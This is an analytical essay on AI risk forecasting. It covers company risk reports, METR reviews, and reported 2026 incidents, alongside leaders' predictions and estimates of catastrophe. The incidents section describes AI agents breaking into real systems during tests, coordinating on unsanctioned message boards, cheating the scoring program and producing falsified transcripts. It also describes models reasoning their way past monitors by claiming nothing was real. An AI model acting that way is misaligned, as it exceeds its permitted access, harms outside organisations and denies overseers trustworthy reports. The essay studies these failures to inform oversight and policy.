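Four years earlier, in February 2019, OpenAI had made a much-debated judgment about the danger of GPT-2, a model that could write passable paragraphs. It announced the model but released only the smallest version. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, OpenAI said that text quality tends to improve with size, so it worried more about misuse of the larger versions and wanted to learn from the smaller ones first. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) calls this "staged release". In August, after releasing the second-largest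 version, OpenAI planned to release the largest within a few months unless a partner's findings or malicious use changed its mind.

OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2 in November. By then it had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had not seen them write code or instructions for doing so. It acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

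That finding could mean that the model was harmless, that the delay worked or that misuse went unnoticed. The first explanation seems most likely, because anyone has been able to download the full model since November 2019 and no major harm from it has become publicly known. OpenAI's more general expectation, that people would misuse text generators more as the output became more reliable, has held up better, but OpenAI gave no date, so it is hard to give it much credit.

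Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release of GPT-2 but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, defended the approach as practice. He argued that if researchers ever built AGI, they would need earlier examples of how to handle risky work, and somebody had to create them. This is a reasonable defence of the decision, but it has no bearing on whether the warning about GPT-2 was accurate.

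### How a company assesses a model now

Companies have since replaced such one-off decisions with written procedures. A company first sets a capability threshold. Its staff and outside testers then try the model on tasks related to that threshold. Finally, the company writes a risk report, in which it uses the test results and the safeguards to argue for a level of risk, such as "very low". It may ask an outside group to check the argument.

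Anthropic's August 2026 report covers three dangers: misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. A misaligned model acts on aims its makers did not intend. The misalignment argument has eight main claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that people have thought of the important ways things could go wrong. The report also includes Claude's own review of the argument.

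Breaking a verdict into claims lets a reviewer accept some and reject others. METR took this approach to Anthropic's February 2026 report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the people using it. Anthropic had considered eight ways this could lead to catastrophe, such as the model copying itself out of the company or poisoning the training data of its successors. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* agrees with the company on five of them and mostly agrees on the other three. It also accepts the overall verdict that the risk was "very low but not negligible", a phrase Anthropic had already used in 2025 for two earlier models.

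But METR was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. If that claim is wrong, good results on the tests are not very reassuring. METR's two major objections were that the model might have recognised that it was being tested and that Anthropic had little evidence of the upper limit of the model's abilities. METR (2026) added that it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

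### A verdict based on 16 employees

Anthropic's February reporting also covered automated research. The fear is that AI could speed up science, including AI research itself, faster than anyone can make it safe. Anthropic concluded that the risk of Opus 4.6 leading to catastrophe in this way was very low.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* reconstructs Anthropic's argument. The company treated AI research as an early warning for other sciences because it knew AI research better. It reasoned that a model could not automate AI research if it could not fully replace one of the company's entry-level researchers. Opus 4.6 was too good for most of the tests of independent work, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

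The most important question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so 16 people who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as 16 who put it at 1%. METR suggested adding an option such as "below 1%".

Five of the 16 participants did not choose "unlikely" at first. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was 15 answers below 50% and one missing.

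METR saw no sign that Anthropic had strongly pressured these employees. Still, following up only with people who give worrying answers is likely to make a survey's results more reassuring. The wording may have had the same effect, because the table containing the question asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

METR's reviewers also doubted that employees could judge this well, since the programmers in METR's 2025 trial had believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. The reviewers pointed out that AI could be dangerous without completely replacing researchers. If it did all the programming and ran all the experiments while people chose the direction, research could still become much faster.

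Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating any dangerous field. METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence.

The verdict was probably right, but the survey did little to support it. A survey that cannot distinguish a 1% chance from a 45% chance might give the same reassuring result for a later model that is nearly able to do the job. The review was also slow. METR officially began it on 6 March and published it on 8 May, and by then Anthropic had built the stronger Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

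### The break-ins of 2026

Events in the summer of 2026 tested how well companies understood their models. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

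OpenAI had some warning. In February it had rated one of its models "High" in cybersecurity for the first time, again as a precaution, but the rating covered what a model could do in an attack, not whether agents would start one during a test. In February and March, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta also took part in METR's pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents inside the companies, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR documented dozens of incidents of misbehaviour, according to The Decoder.

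OpenAI first reported that the agents had wanted to steal the solutions to the cybersecurity test. It then let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, investigate unpaid at its offices for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. Within four hours the agents had developed a cheat that worked on every task, and they then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it. The investigators concluded that the agents' main motive was to find out how that program worked.

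The difference matters for preventing a repeat. A company can stop agents from stealing solutions by storing the solutions elsewhere, but agents that try to deceive whatever grades them could cause trouble on any graded task, and companies use graded tasks throughout training. The investigators also found that 7% of the transcripts they examined were falsified, so OpenAI could not rely on its own records alone to learn what had happened.

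On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It found a fourth in August. In all four, the company had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open.

Anthropic had described milder forms of the same behaviour in earlier safety reports, but it later wrote that its "pre-release auditing did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted systems.

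Anthropic's first explanation was also wrong, or at least incomplete. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that the internet they were using was simulated. It said much the same in a letter to Congress, which it later walked back. Its researchers then reran Claude Mythos 5 from different points in its incident, adding clearer signs that the targets were real. The model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and to "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It regrets relying so heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

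Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that, in a separate incident during British government testing, Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. A failure of isolation cannot explain this incident, because the government's institute had deliberately allowed internet access.

The incidents are consistent with Anthropic's judgment that the risk of catastrophe is very low. No catastrophe occurred, and that judgment did not rule out its models hacking someone. But the incidents are evidence against the narrower belief that testing before release would reveal serious misbehaviour.

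They also weaken one of METR's reasons for confidence, which was that the public had used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. METR was correct about this when it reviewed the model in March. But a serious incident had already happened in January, during Anthropic's own tests of an early version, and nobody noticed it until Anthropic found it in August.

### Models that suspect a test

Anthropic can test its models thousands of times, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Suppose a model recognises 95% of tests and always behaves well in those, but otherwise misbehaves in 10% of the situations where it has the chance. Testers will see it misbehave in 0.5% of their tests, which is 10% of the 5% it doesn't recognise. Running ten times as many tests would make that estimate more precise but no closer to 10%.

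The break-ins suggest that tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Mythos 5 wrote that it was in a simulation and then did things that would have been harmless only in a simulation. A model that takes a test less seriously than real life may behave worse in the test than it would outside it.

Anthropic ran into this problem when it recreated the incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. Before taking such an action, the newer models always wrote that the environment was simulated. This time they were right, so it is unclear what they would have done on the real internet. The lower rate is encouraging, but Anthropic added tests for this behaviour after the incidents, and a model can improve on the tests its makers watch without improving as much elsewhere.

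Monitoring a model's written reasoning is only a partial solution. Anthropic tested whether one set of its newer monitors, which read this reasoning, would have caught the incidents. They would have missed the one involving Mythos 5 because they accepted the model's arguments that nothing real was at stake. Other safeguards that block actions as they happen would have caught it.

### Commercial interests and moving thresholds

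Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, and a finding of high risk could delay the products that investors are paying for. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a newsletter post, lists complaints by the safety campaigner Nathan Calvin, including that the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy drops the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it cannot show that the risks are under control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary flexibility.

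Companies can also gain from sounding dangerous, because a model that can break into other companies' systems is evidently capable. After the July disclosure, an analyst quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* joked that Anthropic was boasting of more break-ins than OpenAI. That motive could explain the disclosure, but it is a less convincing explanation for Anthropic's later admission that its audits had failed and its first account had been wrong.

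Changing thresholds are a more serious problem. Between February and August 2026, Anthropic rewrote its thresholds for automated AI research and novel biological weapons. The new research threshold may be better, given METR's objection that AI could speed up research dramatically without replacing researchers. But if a company can redefine a threshold as its models approach it, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the company is improving the threshold or avoiding crossing it.

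The public wording of Anthropic's August report also suited the company. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

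The gap between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate. The public statement may have been true, but it sounded much more certain than the evidence justified. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but METR thinks the models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

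### What only the companies can see

The best reply to these doubts is that only Anthropic could have done most of this work. It searched roughly 481 million transcripts for further incidents and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. One of the four incidents involved a model that Anthropic had never released, and outsiders would probably not have found out about that incident if the company had kept quiet.

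Companies sometimes publish facts that embarrass them. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic disclosed in August that its filters for biological weapons had been off for 11 months in 133 million exchanges with contractors, and how it downgraded its own February verdict. Amodei argues that Anthropic has also accepted commercial losses for safety, for example by delaying the release of Mythos and supporting a California safety law when regulation was unpopular.

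Outsiders cannot tell how much AI companies leave undisclosed. In September it emerged that OpenAI agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) says OpenAI seems to have known for months. If it knew before July, it had seen agents coordinate on an unsanctioned board before the attack on Hugging Face, and other companies could also have learned from the case had it disclosed it.

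Outside reviewers help even when they find nothing themselves. Anthropic, for example, discovered its fourth incident while collecting transcripts to give to METR. But reviewers usually work on the company's terms. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the trust overseeing Anthropic could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not. METR later reviewed parts of it. For the misalignment section, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

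METR had far more access for its November assessment of research speed. However, much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted from the assessment had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine them. Readers therefore have to trust METR's interpretation as well as its facts.

### What company leaders predicted

Leaders rarely give probabilities, so their predictions do not have Brier scores. Some do at least have deadlines.

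| Who and when | Prediction | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, July 2023 | a "substantial risk" that AI will enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks | 2025 to 2026 | unclear |
| Elon Musk, xAI, April 2024 | AI smarter than any one person | about the end of 2025 | wrong |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, January 2025 | AI agents may "join the workforce" and materially change companies' output | end of 2025 | partly right |
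| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | June to September 2025 | about right at Anthropic, wrong elsewhere |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI may write essentially all code | March 2026 | wrong for most companies |
| Sam Altman, October 2025 | OpenAI's goal of an automated "AI research intern" | September 2026 | probably right, but vague |

Amodei made the predictions about code at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In October 2025 he said that the 90% figure had come true within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. A spokesperson later put the share of AI-written code across Anthropic at 70% to 90%. But Google, which also builds leading models, reported a share of only about half at around the same time, and most companies had adopted AI more slowly than Google. Most listeners took the prediction to be about software in general, and in that sense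 it was wrong.

The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of how much it helps. A programmer might spend a day working out ten important lines and then have a model produce 90 routine ones in a minute. AI would have written 90% of the code but saved the programmer very little time. Programmers were slower with AI in METR's first trial, which was under way in early 2025, around the time Amodei made the prediction.

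Amodei seems to have correctly predicted how well models would write code but overestimated how quickly people outside AI companies would use them. People who run AI companies see new models months early and work with employees who adopt them immediately, so they may easily assume that other workplaces will adopt them just as fast. They also need to attract investors and staff, which gives them a reason to predict the earlier of two plausible dates.

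Musk's prediction was much further off. At the end of 2025 the best models still failed at many software tasks that take a skilled person a day, and they could not reliably run a long project alone. Altman's prediction about agents was closer, since programmers began to rely on them in 2025. But there was little sign that output had changed at companies outside the software industry.

His "research intern" is hard to grade because interns vary so much. In September 2026 OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, which is well beyond any intern. But that was mathematics, and OpenAI had described an assistant for AI research. Amodei's biological warning is even harder to grade. Beginners in the 2025 laboratory trial got no significant help from AI, yet in September 2026 Anthropic judged that a newer model had reached its lower threshold for biological weapons.

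These leaders mostly expected AI progress too early, while the surveys, tournaments and expert panels tended to expect it too late. Hassabis's remark about the Millennium Prize Problems is among the leaders' closest predictions, about two months too early if it referred to AI in general. A date halfway between the leaders' and the panels' would often have been more accurate than either, though nobody seems to have tested this on a full record of leaders' predictions.

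In March 2025 Anthropic made a more ambitious prediction, telling the White House that it expected AI to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. That deadline is now close. AI solved two Millennium Prize Problems in autumn 2026, which is strong evidence that the prediction is right about mathematics, but general-purpose models have not yet produced a comparable result in biology or economics.

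## Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe

The company leaders predicted what would happen within a few months or years. The estimates that matter most for policy are of the chance that AI will kill a large share of humanity, or everyone, by the end of the century. The table lists median estimates from three of the groups described earlier.

| Who and when | Event | Deadline | Median |
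|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | AI causes extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | none | 5% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | the same | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | the same | 2100 | 2.13% |
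| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is slow | the same | 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | the same | 2100 | 10% |

### Different events and different wording

Some of these figures differ because they describe different events. The 2023 survey counted disempowerment, in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future, and it set no deadline. Its median should therefore be higher than an estimate of extinction alone by 2100.

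Different definitions don't fully explain the differences between estimates, though. The same survey asked another random group of researchers about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by people's inability to control AI, and their median was 10%. A disaster with one specified cause can't be more likely than the same disaster from any cause. Naming the cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

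The last four rows are easier to compare because the tournament and the panel asked about nearly the same catastrophe. The panel's slow scenario describes AI as only a capable assistant in 2030, and its rapid scenario describes AI that can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. An expert who gave 2% for the slow scenario and 10% for the rapid one, and thought them equally likely, would put the overall risk at 6%, half the tournament experts' 2022 estimate. The lower figure is surprising because AI advanced faster in the four years between them than most experts predicted. It doesn't show that experts have become less worried, though, because many of the tournament's experts were effective altruists, while the panel's organisers chose people for their prominence.

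Other studies use "catastrophe" much more loosely. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts gave each of 24 risks more than a 5% chance of catastrophic harm, even with practical precautions. The risks include inequality and environmental damage, so "catastrophic harm" here presumably means something much milder than the death of a tenth of humanity.

The way people express a probability can affect their estimates even more than the definition does. In a survey of the public connected with the 2022 tournament, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute thought this would affect the tournament's participants less, since most of the experts already had views on extinction risk and superforecasters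 are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would change an estimate by a factor of a thousand.

### What four safe years show

AI has not caused extinction since 2022, which favours the superforecasters' 0.38% over the experts' 3%, but only very slightly. Suppose the risk is the same in each of the 78 years from 2022 to 2100. The 3% estimate then implies a yearly risk of about 0.039%, and the 0.38% estimate implies about 0.005%. The chances of surviving the first four years are:

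- 0.97^(4/78) = 0.9984 on the experts' estimate
- 0.9962^(4/78) = 0.9998 on the superforecasters' estimate

The second divided by the first is about 1.001, so an observer who initially trusted both groups equally would now favour the superforecasters by 50.03 to 49.97. At the same yearly rates, it would take about 2,000 years without a catastrophe for the observer to favour them by two to one.

The risk is unlikely to be the same every year. People who worry about extinction mostly expect the danger to come from systems more capable than today's. If they are right, the early years carry less of the risk, and surviving them is even weaker evidence against a high estimate.

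### Accuracy and persuasion

Outcomes can't show which of the two views is right, so the tournament's organisers hoped to judge between them by forecasting skill. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

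The high and low estimates may still not be equally good. Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. If two people give similar answers about 2024, events in 2024 can't show which of them is right about 2100.

Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. The institute is testing whether people with this ability also forecast the long run more accurately. But people often assume that others think as they do, so someone with a typical opinion has an advantage at this task even if that opinion is wrong. A commenter on the institute's announcement noted that a few forecasters with outstanding records gave higher estimates of AI catastrophe than the average superforecaster, but admitted that the sample was tiny and possibly biased.

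The tournament's discussions changed few minds. Karger and his colleagues suggest that this was because participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views and faced little risk of embarrassment over forecasts that nobody could check for decades. Critics thought the participants had simply not engaged properly with each other's arguments.

### Where the two sides part

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested the critics' explanation with a smaller project in April and May 2023. It was an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. The participants were eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven researchers concerned about AI. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

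Sceptical and concerned participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because governments had begun to take AI risk seriously. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they disagreed.

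The participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible "cruxes", events that might change people's estimates depending on whether they happen by 2030. The table shows four that they turned into forecasting questions. For each event, it gives each group's probability that the event will happen, followed by the group's estimate of existential risk if it does and if it does not.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
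|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.10% |
| AI supplies the key to a Millennium Prize Problem or another famous mathematical problem | 10% | 20% / 24% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their own estimates | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |

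The METR question was among the best cruxes. For the median pair of opponents, knowing the answer would narrow the gap between their estimates by roughly 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. If the answer were "yes", the sceptics' estimate would rise tenfold but remain far below the concerned group's.

AI solved two Millennium Prize Problems in autumn 2026, so the mathematics event has probably happened, although the rules leave that decision to a panel. Both groups had thought the event unlikely, the concerned group more so, and neither expected it to change their estimate of the danger much. It may therefore do almost nothing to settle the argument about extinction, even though it surprised most forecasters of AI's abilities.

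The last two rows show whom each side trusts. The concerned group would be much less worried if safety researchers changed their minds. The same news would not affect the median sceptic, and the sceptics would pay more attention to other superforecasters. Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants treated a change of mind as a sign of new evidence, rather than as a reason to copy others' opinions.

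A consistent forecaster with a low estimate also can't expect it to rise much. Today's probability has to equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone who now says 0.1% can see at most a 10% chance that they will say 1% or more in 2030, because a 10% chance of saying 1% already adds 0.1% to that average.

The two groups largely agreed that AI would become powerful. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. They disagreed about what would follow, with the concerned group expecting AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045 and the sceptics expecting this in 2450. Their estimates of the chance of a bad outcome over the next thousand years, including the death of half of humanity or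 widespread misery, were much closer, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. Superforecasters have underestimated AI's progress, but correcting that error would not by itself resolve the disagreement.

Much of the remaining disagreement was about which outcome needs explaining. Sceptics thought many things would all have to go wrong for everyone to die, while concerned participants thought many things would all have to go right for people to survive alongside machines cleverer than themselves. A hypothetical calculation shows how much this matters. If extinction requires five independent failures, each with a 25% chance, its probability is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. If survival requires five independent successes, each with a 95% chance, the probability of disaster is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. These results are close to the two groups' starting medians, and more data on AI benchmarks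 would not show which calculation is right.

### The case against using these numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to such estimates partly on grounds of political legitimacy. A government that restricts what people may do should be able to justify the restriction to those who lose by it. If officials ban the release of downloadable models because of a 3% chance of extinction, they have to explain where the 3% came from, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can.

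Forecasters have no similar past cases and no generally accepted model with which to justify a probability of extinction by AI. The best-known models of AI, such as Cotra's, estimate when advanced systems will arrive, and even a perfect estimate of that date would not show whether people would lose control of them.

The remaining option is to rely on the forecaster's record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone with an excellent record of predicting elections who announces that aliens will land within a year. Few people would believe this forecast, because skill at predicting elections is no evidence of skill at predicting alien landings. They also read the explanations tournament participants gave for their estimates and found mostly speculation, for example that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to help computers run faster.

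The tournament and the adversarial collaboration largely support them on this point. Nobody has shown skill at estimating the risk of extinction, and estimates vary widely even among people who have studied the same arguments. A quarter of the tournament's AI experts put the risk at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

Their claim that the estimates are probably too high is weaker. They point out that people who believe in AI's power are more likely to study it, and that worried people may be more attracted to forecasting. But they deliberately leave out reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof should fall on those who want restrictions. This may be a good rule for politics, but it is not evidence about how large the risk is. They also say that if officials trust anyone's estimates, they should trust forecasting specialists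 over AI experts. On AI progress, at least, the tournament results published since then support trusting the AI experts instead.

A probability estimate also may not show how worried somebody is. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because her estimate of disaster was only 15%. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration considered 1% a high risk. Another thought that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying were both "too damn high" and should lead to the same policy.

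### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

In a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander wrote that uncertainty is a problem for both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction, but if nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to be confident about what would increase it. They recommend policies that help even if the danger is negligible, and Englander adds that the policies should also help if the danger is high.

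A government that refuses to state a probability of catastrophe still implies one when it decides whether to adopt a safety rule. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion a year, and the government is normally willing to spend $10 million to save a life. The rule is worth its cost if it saves an average of at least 100 lives a year, counting lives abroad equally. A catastrophe that killed 10% of humanity would kill about 800 million people. If the rule would prevent one in every hundred such catastrophes, it breaks even at a yearly risk of 1 in 80,000, or a total risk of about 0.1% by 2100. A government that rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the risk were lower than that.

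All the medians in the first table for such a catastrophe are well above 0.1%, so the disagreement between forecasters doesn't matter for this rule. It would matter if the rule prevented only one catastrophe in 10,000, because the break-even risk would then be about 9%. Officials can use a break-even point to judge whether they need a precise estimate of the risk, though Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly object that it isn't itself an estimate. Because the break-even point depends on how well the rule would work, officials also need evidence on that.

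Other defenders of forecasting point to early indicators, which people can check much sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031, which implies a roughly 16% to 18% chance of one by then. The superforecasters seem to accept that AI will probably do serious harm and to doubt mainly that a disaster would grow large enough to kill most people.

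Early indicators can improve forecasts of such disasters, but the adversarial collaboration suggests that no single indicator will do much to resolve the disagreement about extinction. Several surprising events together might do more, but Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask how participants would react to combinations of them.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay observed that officials need to know how a policy would change the risk, but a single probability already includes the forecaster's guess about what governments will do. Someone might say 0.4% because they expect strict regulation, and citing that figure as proof that regulation is unnecessary would be circular. Conditional forecasts avoid this by estimating the risk with and without the regulation, provided that forecasters consider only the regulation's effects. Most participants in the collaboration seem to have also considered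 what each event would reveal about the world. For example, a government might pass strict laws because AI had already become alarming, and the risk would then be higher where such laws passed, even if the laws reduced it.

People may also be poor at making conditional forecasts about extinction. The collaboration asked what the risk would be if AI caused two deadly or very costly disasters of increasing size by 2030. The concerned group's median was 37% when participants spent about ten minutes on the question, but 17% when they spent about an hour on a more detailed version. The second figure was lower than their estimate without any such disasters. Concerned participants mostly expected new AI policies to make little difference to their views, but several lowered their estimates within weeks because of governments' response to AI.

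### Acting without an agreed probability

Robust decision making, Lempert and his colleagues' approach to deep uncertainty, starts with a policy and considers probabilities later. Analysts look for the assumptions under which a promising policy fails badly, then try to change the policy so that it fails less often.

This invented example uses three of the probabilities above. Suppose a disaster would do 1,000 units of harm. Testing models before release does 2 units of harm and halves the risk, while banning more powerful models does 50 units of harm and cuts the risk by 90%. The table shows the expected total harm, including harm from the policy itself. "Largest regret" is the largest gap in any column between a policy's expected harm and that of the best policy.

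| Policy | If the risk is 0.12% | If the risk is 3% | If the risk is 20% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 1.2 | 30 | 200 | 130 |
| Testing | 2.6 | 17 | 102 | 32 |
| Ban | 50.1 | 53 | 70 | 49 |

Testing is the best policy only in the middle column, but compared with the alternatives it is never far from the best. A government could choose it without deciding whether the sceptics or the concerned group are right.

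The result also depends on the other assumptions. If testing removes only a tenth of the risk, its largest regret rises to 112 and the ban looks safer. Testing has to remove at least about 42% of the risk to keep its advantage. The choice therefore depends partly on the quality of the tests, for which there is at least some evidence, as well as on the probability of extinction. The evidence from 2026 is not very reassuring, because Anthropic's audits gave it no warning of the behaviour behind its models' break-ins. The government might therefore add a second safeguard, such as stronger isolation of models during tests, and run the comparison again.

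Values affect the result too. Some people consider extinction vastly worse than any other disaster because it would prevent all future lives. If the disaster counts as 100,000 units of harm instead of 1,000, the ban ties with testing at a risk of 0.12% and does far better at the higher risks. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that this reasoning, taken far enough, makes even a tiny risk of extinction outweigh everything else. Robust decision making can show which policies depend on the weight given to future lives, but it can't determine what that weight should be.
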